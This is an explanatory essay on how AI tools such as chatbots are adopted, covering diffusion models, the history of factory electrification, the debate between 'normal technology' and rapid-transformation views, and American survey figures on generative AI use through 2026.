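# How AI tools become ordinary: fast adoption, expectations of sudden transformation, and planning for both

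## The claim, its rivals and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools are computer programs that write, summarise, translate, answer questions or produce code in response to requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. In the four years since, these tools have spread to offices, schools and homes across much of the world, mostly for small jobs, while public debate has largely been about whether AI will soon upend work, the economy or politics. People who study the tools disagree about how fast they are spreading, how much they change, and what governments and employers should do in the meantime. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because people use one word, usually "adoption", for several different things.

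A chatbot answers typed or spoken requests in a conversation, while an AI agent carries out a job in many steps, opening files and running other software with little supervision. Both run on general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. By December 2026 these systems could do far more than office work. The newsletter *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, a model from Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

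### One clerk and her emails

Most people use these tools for more ordinary tasks. For example, a housing office clerk with a backlog of complaints might paste a tenant's letter into a chatbot, ask for a polite reply, correct two sentences and send it. Her employer may have no policy on AI, and her colleagues may not know she used a chatbot.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The model behind the chatbot could write a decent reply to a complaint before the clerk ever tried it. *Deployment* is when a company makes a capability available to users in a product, in this case a website that the clerk can open at her desk. *Adoption* begins when she starts to use it. Researchers measure adoption as a share of a population over a stated period. The period matters because the share of the office's staff who have ever tried a chatbot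 may be several times the share who used one last week. For the same reason, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of how Microsoft's developers took up two AI agents, splits adoption into first use and retention, meaning whether the person keeps using the tool.

That study also describes a measurement problem that fits the clerk's case. Researchers who look for AI use in public traces, such as the labels that coding tools leave on a programmer's work, have to count anyone without a trace as a non-user, including people whose use is hidden. An employer who relies on official software licences to learn how many staff use AI will make the same mistake.

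*Depth of use* means how often, for how long and for which tasks an adopter uses a tool. A count of weekly users doesn't measure it, because a clerk who drafts one letter a week with a chatbot counts the same as a colleague who uses it for a whole caseload. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object that many claims of rapid adoption rest on how many people have access to a new capability, when the useful questions are how many use it, for how long and for what.

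*Diffusion* is the broadest of these terms. Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose theory most of this literature starts from, defined it as the process by which an innovation is communicated over time among the members of a social system. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) concludes from his account that organisations and social influence shape adoption as much as individual attitudes do. Here the word also covers the changes people and organisations make to use the technology well. In the housing office, that would mean rewriting the complaints procedure, deciding who answers for a wrong reply, and perhaps giving the clerk different work, none of which has happened when she presses "send". Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from new method to changed institution into four stages, each with a speed limit.

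*Normalisation* is the process by which people stop remarking on a tool and come to expect it as part of daily life. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes the moment at which drafting with a model becomes the normal way to produce a certain type of text, after which people keep doing it "less through evaluation than through habit". Normalisation is therefore poor evidence of quality, since clerks may accept a tool because they have found its drafts reliable or because they have stopped checking them. A *general-purpose technology* is one, such as electricity, that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. People disagree less about whether AI belongs in that class than about what follows if it does.

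### The claim in three parts

One reading of the past four years has three parts:

1. Use of AI tools spreads quickly.
2. It spreads through ordinary tasks, like the clerk's letter.
3. Institutions should therefore plan for wide use soon, and should not wait for a dramatic event to prompt them.

Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2025) plausibly explains this fast adoption by noting that the tools run on existing digital infrastructure and that people use them by typing or speaking, without special training. Anthropic sells such tools and has an interest in this explanation, but it is easy to check against the clerk's morning, when she needed no new machine, course or permission.

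Some of the evidence for the second part comes from people who doubt the first. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most tasks are mundane, even in high-risk professions. The American Medical Association's surveys of doctors, for example, count those who use AI to transcribe their dictated notes among AI users. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) is the text of a talk that Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, gave to historians that November. In his introduction to it, he writes that adoption of generative AI has so far been "totally normal, and boring even". He says people hear about a tool from early users, try it, and keep it if it helps.

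The third part is advice, and it rests on a further premise, that ordinary use can do harm before anyone has written rules for it. In the autumn of 2025, for example, staff of the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, including ChatGPT. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that most of the data came from the departments that provide care and support, and that the files included documents under the Dutch Youth Act. The council discovered the uploads through a sample check of its outgoing data traffic. On 23 October it reported the matter to the data protection authority and banned its staff from using public AI websites. It could not establish how much data had been uploaded. The broadcaster NOS later reported that more than 1,000 documents had been uploaded in a single month, and that OpenAI had not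 confirmed deleting them.

Eindhoven's ban on the sites did nothing for residents whose files had already leaked, though a defender of waiting could say that the city did act, and on the same day it reported the leak. The council knew about the leak only because somebody had thought to sample the traffic. One city cannot show how common this is, but *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026), a trade-press report from Human Resources Director, suggests that the sequence is familiar, with workers turning to outside AI tools while training and oversight lag.

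Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is sharpest for dangers that nobody has yet observed. It is milder for uses like the clerk's, because an employer can find out this week what staff are pasting into chatbots, and a rule about residents' files does not depend on forecasts of what AI will do in 2030.

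### Three rival positions

Some people expect AI to transform society suddenly. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the economist Anton Korinek among those who think AI will substitute for a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind the scenario AI 2027, expect still more. They think AI will automate AI research, so that each model helps to build a better one. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60 per cent chance of this automation by 2028, according to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks that on current trends superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but adds that they might not.

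Narayanan and Kapoor hold that real diffusion is slow, regardless of user counts. They set out this "normal technology" view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and Tawil places the economist Daron Acemoglu near them. They expect AI, like electricity, to have large effects that take decades, because people learn slowly and organisations change even more slowly. Their view does not assume that capabilities will stall, and they say neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept it. Vinsel partly belongs in this group, since he thinks most people take up new technologies only once they are obviously useful. That is hard to reconcile with the first part of the claim, though his word "boring" supports the second.

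Another position, more common as a mood than as a worked-out argument, is that the tools matter little. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, comes closest to arguing it. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) denies that AI works as advertised and wonders whether society has grown used to inflated claims. Yet she calls AI a major societal problem whether or not it works, so she can hardly think it trivial. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to maintain that the systems can do nothing of substance, though it is little evidence of whether tenants now get better letters. Vinsel partly answers that question by arguing that people trust their own experience over hype and stop using what doesn't work for them. That holds where people choose the tool, but as Vinsel concedes, when a manager imposes it, the manager decides. Continued use is then much weaker evidence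 that the tool works for the people using it.

### How "fast" and "gradual" can both be true

Much of the dispute between the claim and the normal technology view fades once we recognize that "fast" describes growth in the number of users, while "gradual" describes change in how society works. Simple arithmetic shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the housing office employs a hundred people on forty-hour weeks, and all of them use a chatbot for half an hour a week. Adoption is then 100 per cent, but the tool is used for only 1.25 per cent of working hours. If it makes people a quarter more productive during that half-hour, the office gets about 0.3 per cent more done, which no manager would notice. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the same thesis, gives figures of this kind for the United States. A large share of adults use generative AI, but they use it for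 a small share of working hours, and it raises labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Narayanan also assigns a different measure to each stage, with benchmarks (standard tests) for capability, surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for how organisations later adapt. Surveys can therefore be right that adoption is rising fast even when productivity figures correctly show little change.

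In the same calculation, if the half-hour grew to ten hours a week, for example because agents took over whole cases, the gain would rise to about 6 per cent with no change in the number of users. User counts are therefore a poor way to detect an abrupt change once most people have adopted the tools. Averages can also hide large effects on particular groups. Narayanan compares AI to the internet, which he says had small effects on overall productivity but still decimated some professions, whose members would hardly have called the change gradual.

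Separating the two quantities does not refute the first rival, because people who expect sudden transformation are describing a future in which the current relation between them no longer holds. The two camps now disagree less about that future than their reputations suggest. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will broadly be a normal technology until *strong AGI* exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, and faster and more cheaply. All five also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether that will happen, and about whether such a system could be developed in a laboratory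 or would first need years of gradual exposure to the real world.

One of their shared forecasts, made in the essay, is that AI systems in early 2029 will probably not be able to discover new science independently. That forecast looks less safe now, because the Riemann proof arrived a year after publication, although Alpöge worked on it with Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply, without contradicting themselves, that a proof is a capability and that their view concerns what people and organisations do with capabilities. That is fair, but it means that famous results cannot test their view. Evidence against it would have to come from working hours, job descriptions and procedures changing much faster than they did with earlier technologies.

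## How a new technology spreads

When researchers plot the share of people who use a new technology against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S. It climbs slowly, then steeply, and flattens once few non-users are left. The curve doesn't show how extensively people use the technology, which took decades longer to grow in the best-documented historical cases.

Rogers explained the shape by differences between people. He assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve around the average date, and he divided the curve at one and two standard deviations (a measure of spread) to get five groups. In a housing office of a hundred people, two or three would be innovators, who try a chatbot because it is new and don't much mind if it fails. The next 13 or 14 would be early adopters, whom colleagues ask for advice. The 34 people in the early majority wait until somebody they know has had good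 results, and the 34 in the late majority wait until it is awkward not to use the tool. The last 16, whom Rogers called laggards, judge a new tool by how they have always done the job. The group sizes follow from where Rogers divided the curve and are not empirical findings.

He also wrote that people adopt a thing sooner when it is clearly better than what they have, fits their habits, is simple, can be tried cheaply and produces results that others can see. Chatbots are simple and cheap to try, but their results are less visible, because the clerk's colleagues see a decent letter and may never learn how she wrote it.

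### The logistic curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn seed in the Midwestern United States. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the measurement of diffusion back to that study. In 1961 Edwin Mansfield used a similar method on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required firms to buy expensive equipment. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

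A(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

- A(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t.
- K is the ceiling, the share that will adopt in the end.
- r is the speed of adoption. A larger r makes the middle of the S steeper.
- t0 is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of K and is growing fastest.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula follows from the assumption that growth in adoption at any moment equals rA(1 - A/K). The first part, rA, increases with the number of users, because existing users bring in new ones. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as adoption, A, nears the ceiling, K, because fewer people remain to join.

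Suppose the ceiling K is 80 per cent and the early growth rate r is 0.5 a year. At first the number of users doubles about every 17 months. At the midpoint, adoption rises by 10 percentage points a year, and it takes just under nine years to go from 8 to 72 per cent. With a ceiling of 40 per cent, the early curve would look nearly the same, so forecasters can't reliably tell from the first few years where adoption will level off.

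Economists have proposed quite different explanations for the S-shaped curve of adoption. In what Fink and colleagues call epidemic models, people learn about a technology from existing users, so the news spreads like an infection. In rank models, firms differ in size, skills and ownership, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it, without needing to learn from others. If a few firms find it worthwhile early, most somewhat later and a few very late, the total number of adopters also follows an S-curve. We therefore can't tell why people adopted a technology just because its spread fits the curve. An employer who wants more staff to use a tool would need to know the reason, since demonstrations help if people lack information but do little if the tool doesn't suit their work.

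### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Each remaining person adopts at the rate p + qF. The coefficient p represents independent adoption, prompted by an advertisement, a news story or curiosity. The coefficient q represents imitation, which adds more to the rate as F grows because there are more users to copy. Multiplying this rate by the share of people still to adopt gives the flow of new adopters, (p + qF)(1 - F).

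With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are typical values for consumer products, only 3.6 per cent of eventual users have adopted after a year. The total reaches 15 per cent after three years and 33 per cent after five. New adoption peaks at

ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. By then 46 per cent have adopted, and the rest are joining at a rate of 11 per cent of all eventual users a year. From that point the flow shrinks, although the total keeps rising and passes 80 per cent by year ten.

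If making a tool free and available at a web address triples p to 0.09 and leaves q unchanged, the model gives a rough estimate of 3.1 years for new adoption to peak. Doubling q instead gives about 4.1 years. Publicity and easy access can therefore bring the peak forward considerably even if imitation gets no stronger, which may matter for a tool that people often use out of their colleagues' sight. If p is at least as large as q, new adoption falls from the first day.

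Neither formula accounts for a manager who orders the whole office to start using the tool at once, or for people who try it and give up. Both also count all adopters equally, regardless of how extensively they use the tool.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

The S-curve depends on measuring the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when measured by how intensively people use them. For example, the share of firms with at least one telephone line cannot exceed 100 per cent, but firms can go on adding lines and making more calls for decades.

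Economic historians estimate a technology's adoption lag and intensity of use in each country. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years, with newer technologies arriving faster than old ones. Intensity of use depends on how many producers use the technology and how much of it each one uses, so it is a broader measure than depth of use, which covers only adopters.

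In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated how late 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively they were used. They observed that curves of a technology's use over time, such as telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, have much the same shape in different countries. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country uses it less. After allowing for the effect of income on demand, they put the average lag at 42 years and the average intensity in non-Western countries at 47 per cent of the Western level.

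Over the two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon new technologies arrived but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. Comin (2016) notes that spindles and steamships were slow to arrive everywhere, and much slower outside the West, while mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other. Yet average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in diffusion account for about three-quarters of this widening, and in the twentieth century the cause is the growing gap in intensity. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

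Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, adding recent digital and renewable-energy ones. Average lags fell from 50 years for technologies before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000, but developing economies still used technologies at 53 per cent of the intensity of advanced economies. They found signs that this gap is closing for technologies since 2000, but these technologies are recent, so it is still uncertain how intensively countries will use them in the long run.

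A company can make an AI chatbot available in most of the world on the same day, which nearly eliminates the arrival lag. The historical record gives no reason to expect the gap in use to disappear too. This evidence compares countries, so it doesn't establish what will happen between two offices in one city. But when American factories electrified, the same gap between having a technology and using it well appeared inside single firms.

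### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a delayed payoff in a 1990 paper comparing the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what happened on the factory floor.

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and if the engine failed, the entire factory could stop.

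Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first drove machinery with it in 1883. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. For the next decade, most owners who bought motors used them to turn their existing shafts. In 1895 an engineering professor visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, that drew its power from a dam upriver. He found the motors in the basement, beside the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's old shafts.

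This swap allowed power to come from a distant river and run machinery more steadily, but the mill kept its belts and rows of looms. Many owners had good reason not to make even this change. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but Devine adds that large plants could still run more cheaply on their own steam engines. At the turn of the century, steam supplied about 80 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery.

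Factories then moved to group drive, in which a motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines, so one cluster could run while another stood idle. The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, factories started adopting it in the 1920s. Because a machine with its own motor could stand anywhere a wire could reach, managers could place machines in the order of the work. Builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories because the roof no longer had to carry the shafts.

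Electricity overtook steam as the main source of motive power by 1920, and by 1929 electric motors made up about 78 per cent of capacity. Output per hour of work in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell by about 5 per cent. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise. David found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, so a few sectors can't explain the change.

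David, quoted in Faster, Please!, argues that the change took some forty years mainly because owners could not profit from replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water. They waited for the old buildings to wear out. Waiting made sense for each owner, so better information about motors would not have sped up the change much.

Writers on AI tend to give electrification a little too much weight as a precedent. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge and compare American electrification with Britain's to show how much the setting matters. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, considers electrification a good precedent but gives equal weight to two other productivity booms. The great boom after the Second World War did not come from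 radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s faded early. A long delay therefore doesn't guarantee a large productivity gain.

The case suggests that AI tools may spread faster than electric motors did, though the largest gains may still take time. Factory owners were slow to buy motors largely because they had money tied up in plant, and a chatbot needs no plant. But they gained most after they had redesigned the work, and a clerk who uses a chatbot to draft the same letters under the same complaints procedure is at roughly the same stage as the Taftville mill in 1895.

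### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this kind of history to AI. They split development into two stages, methods and products, and diffusion into two more, early adoption and adaptation. The examples and most of the limits below come from Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Researchers crowd into the same ideas, and some skills need data from real use |
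| Products | An AI editor for computer code | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | People learn slowly, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Products and services tailored closely to each person | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of how use limits the development of methods. A car company can improve its software only with data from cars driving on real roads, and it has to start with easy conditions because crashes kill people. Each improvement lets the cars drive in slightly harder conditions and collect better data. This process took more than two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, contrasts it with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of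 training. AlphaZero could practise at the speed of its computers because losing a game did no harm and the rules determined who had won.

How much this limit matters depends on how much valuable work resembles driving. Second Thoughts notes that people who expect rapid change think coding is more like chess, because an AI can improve at it in the laboratory, and that some of them expect the resulting skills to carry over to other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are not like chess. They also point out that staff know much that their organisations never write down, so a model can't learn it by reading. For example, a housing office has probably never written down which landlords ignore its letters.

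The gap between capability and reliability limits products. In an example that Second Thoughts quotes from the essay, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam. But the exam overemphasises subject knowledge, which such models are good at retrieving, and lawyers spend most of their day on other work. A company that wants to sell a legal assistant still has to make it reliable at that work.

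The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses early adoption in highly consequential tasks separately, arguing that safety concerns slow the spread of AI where errors can do serious harm. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for patient records, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

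The example is better evidence that caution is needed than that people are cautious. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had implemented the tool since 2017. It did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, and no formal system monitored its performance at different sites. Hospitals adopted it widely before a study in a medical journal showed how poorly it worked. Safety concerns slow adoption where somebody must test a product before use, or where failures are as visible as a car crash, but a missed case of sepsis is much harder to trace to software.

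Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that individual habits change slowly but fairly steadily, whereas institutions can stay stuck for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in a highly computerised economy, AI often speeds up tasks that were not causing the delay. Suppose a tenant's complaint takes ten working days to settle, and a clerk spends one hour writing the reply. A chatbot that cuts the hour to ten minutes helps the clerk, but the tenant still waits ten days if the delay comes from an inspection or a manager's signature.

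### Which steps AI tools skip

AI tools skip some of the steps that slowed earlier technologies. Most office workers need no new hardware and little training to use them. Software companies can also add AI to programs that people already use, so new functions can appear overnight.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the spread of AI with that of the internet in the 1990s. People first heard about the internet when a computer was too expensive, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a slow connection a few years later, by which time they had some practice. Prices, speeds and skills improved together. With AI, companies deploy new capabilities immediately, and everybody has to decide straight away whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that removing the early barriers to access "probably made diffusion slightly faster", while making it feel dramatically faster. "Slightly"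 may be too low for the early part of the S-curve, where price and access matter most, and the overall speed remains in dispute. It is a more plausible estimate for the redesign of work, which most electrified factories had barely begun when their motors were already running.

Adopting AI tools still requires that redesign and still raises the question of liability. A faster model doesn't settle whether the clerk, the landlord or the software company is responsible when a letter misstates a tenant's rights. In medicine, malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all restrain careless use, though the sepsis tool shows that device regulation can have gaps. AI companies have begun to act as though these later stages matter. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere fit its models into their operations.

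The best argument that adaptation could go faster this time is that AI might do some of the adapting. Second Thoughts suggests that a sufficiently flexible system could fit itself to an existing job, whereas earlier machines forced firms to rearrange the job around them. It also suggests that start-ups could outcompete slower firms. Electrification gives the second idea some support, because a manufacturer putting up a new building had no old shafts to write off. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he does not expect even self-improving AI to be an exception. But he and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that such AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

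Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that people and organisations set the pace. They announce a research organisation whose study of the bottlenecks will include how fast AI is spreading and whether it could come to improve itself. A start-up can avoid the bottlenecks that come from old habits and procedures, but not so easily the legal ones, because a tenant who receives an incorrect letter can take a new company to the same court as an old one.

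## How quickly people took up AI tools

In August 2026, 60.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and 40.5 per cent of those with jobs used it for work. These figures come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a survey series that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming began two years earlier. Estimates of use at work from other surveys range from 15 to 53 per cent, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and in the groups of people they cover.

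### The American survey series

In August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming ran what they describe in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) as the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at work and elsewhere. They have repeated it every quarter since. The questions are part of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online labour market survey that has run since 2020.

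Each wave of the survey covers about 5,000 people. According to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the survey company Qualtrics draws them from an online panel of about 15 million members, who receive roughly two dollars for each survey they complete. The members chose to join, so they are not a random sample of Americans. To compensate, Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by sex, age, race, education, income and region. The economists then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of employment.

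Weighting can't remove every bias. People who fill in online surveys for small payments may be quicker to try a chatbot than others of the same age and education. But the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those of other surveys from 2024, including one that recruited people by random postal address and reached some without internet access. This agreement is reassuring about the early waves and slightly less so about the later ones.

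*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, counts employed people as users if they answer yes to either "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" or a question about use outside the job. Neither question specifies a time period, so respondents decide for themselves whether to include something they tried months ago.

In the first wave, 44.6 per cent of adults under 65 used generative AI for some purpose, and 33.3 per cent of the employed used it for work. Older articles often give lower figures. For example, Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites 39.6 per cent for late 2024 from a 2025 version of the research, while the current series gives 46.3 per cent for November 2024.

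Overall use has since grown by about 8 percentage points a year, much more slowly than before the survey began. ChatGPT had been public for only about 20 months in August 2024, so use must have grown by an average of roughly 26 points a year to reach 44.6 per cent. If adoption is following an S-curve, the steepest part probably came before anyone was measuring it this way. Use could still level off at 65 per cent or at 90 per cent.

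### The fall in work use

Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, put work use at 45.2 per cent in May 2026. By August it had fallen to 40.5 per cent, about the same as in November 2025. The tracker does not explain the fall. Overall use fell only from 61.8 to 60.8 per cent, so the change was mainly in answers about work.

The observed fall of 4.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 included 13,920 employed people whose occupation the economists could identify, or about 3,500 per wave. If these were simple random samples and nothing had changed, two waves would differ by more than 2.3 points only about one time in twenty. Heavy weighting makes the estimates less precise, but even if it doubled their variance, that threshold would rise only to about 3.3 points.

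That calculation accounts only for random sampling error. A change in the kind of person who joins the panel, or in the screening that removes careless respondents and suspected bots, could also move the result by several points even if workers' habits stayed the same.

There is also little sign of a seasonal dip. Work use rose from 35.1 to 37.4 per cent between May and August 2025, even though people on summer holiday might be less likely to think of themselves as using AI for work. One earlier summer is limited evidence, but it counts against a regular summer fall of this size. The series fell once before, from 33.3 to 31.0 per cent between August and November 2024, and then rose for six waves in a row.

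The tracker lists no change in wording, but respondents can still come to understand the same words differently. For instance, workers might stop thinking of a drafting button in their email program as "Generative AI". Reported use could then fall while actual use kept growing, but it is hard to see why this would happen so suddenly.

The fall could also be real. The tracker's estimate of the share of working hours spent with AI fell too, although it comes from the same respondents and so isn't independent evidence. But the best outside check, a Gallup poll in August 2026, found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI in their role at least a few times a year, up from the 52 per cent that Kemp (2026) reported for the second quarter in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. The share using it a few times a week or more also rose, from 30 to 32 per cent. A drop of nearly five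 points across the American workforce would probably have shown up in those figures.

Another American series fell similarly in 2025. Futurism (2025) reported that a Stanford economist's measure of generative AI use at work had dropped from 46 per cent in June to 37 per cent in September, and took this as a sign that adoption was faltering. But the series by Bick and his colleagues rose over roughly the same months. The fall in August 2026 therefore seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey than a widespread retreat from AI, though the evidence is indirect. Another wave near 40 per cent would make a real decline much more plausible.

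### The comparison with personal computers and the internet

According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. The figures for computers come from the Current Population Survey, which asked employed Americans in 1984, 1989, 1993 and several later years whether they used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues copied that wording for their question, so the two series measure much the same thing.

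The result depends on the start date chosen for each technology. The economists count from the first mass-market product, which was ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI and the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers. Work use of AI passed 44 per cent between February and May 2026, nearly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Three times that is a little over ten years, so computers would have reached the same level around the end of 1991.

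No government survey took place that year, so the date is an estimate based on the 1989 and 1993 results. AI would have taken about 40 per cent as long as computers did if computers reached 44 per cent just after the 1989 survey, and about 28 per cent as long if they reached it just before the 1993 survey. "A third" is a fair but approximate summary.

If we count from earlier launches, the Apple II in 1977 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, computers took more than 14 years and AI nearly six, so AI is still much faster. The old question also did not say "personal", so an office worker in 1984 using a terminal connected to a large central machine could answer yes, which makes computer adoption look faster.

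In an early version of the comparison, 40 per cent of American adults had taken up generative AI within two years, against 20 per cent within three years for PCs. Narayanan and Kapoor, responding to that version, object that it ignores how much a PC cost and how many hours people spent using one. The cheapest IBM PC cost 1,565 dollars without a monitor in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone or an office computer could try ChatGPT for free.

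The objection about price explains the fast adoption but does not disprove it. A housing office that wants to know how many of its clerks already use a chatbot has no reason to adjust the count for price. Price matters more when people treat adoption as a sign of economic importance. An employer who had spent thousands of dollars on a computer had presumably decided that it would be useful and had good reason to make sure somebody used it, whereas a clerk can try a free chatbot without first deciding that it is useful. The PC figures therefore largely reflect purchases by employers, while the AI figures include many workers who started using the tools on their own.

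The economists count the internet's adoption from 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic. European data allow a rough version of the same comparison. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, paired each country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 with the year in which a similar share of its people used the internet. In the 16 countries with a close enough match, that year fell between 2003 and 2010. Counting from 1995, the internet took 8 to 15 years to reach the level of use that generative AI reached in about three.

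The difference is larger in these 16 countries than is typical, because the comparison excludes countries such as Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, where internet use in the first suitable survey was already well above AI use in 2025. Chatbots also had a head start because their users were already online.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Much of the variation comes from how often somebody has to use AI to count as a user. Gallup's figure of 53 per cent of American employees in August 2026 includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year. In the same survey, 32 per cent use it at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent use it daily.

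*AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) puts the same three measures at 45, 23 and 10 per cent for August 2025, based on a survey of 23,068 employees. Over the following year, the share of frequent users rose by nine points and the share of all users by eight, so the share of occasional users did not grow. New people were still starting to use AI, but about as many others were moving from occasional to frequent use.

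Figures from even a single polling company can look inconsistent. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, October 2026) describes a study by Gallup and two other organisations in which 28 per cent of employees used AI at least weekly and 54 per cent had not used it at work. In Gallup's regular series, at most 47 per cent never use it. The study ran over two years, so older answers may explain some of the difference.

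Polls of all adults include home use and retired people. In an Ipsos poll for the research group Epoch AI, published in April, half of American adults said they had used an AI service in the past week (*Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026). *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) found that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. That rise is far too large to be chance in samples of about 2,000 people.

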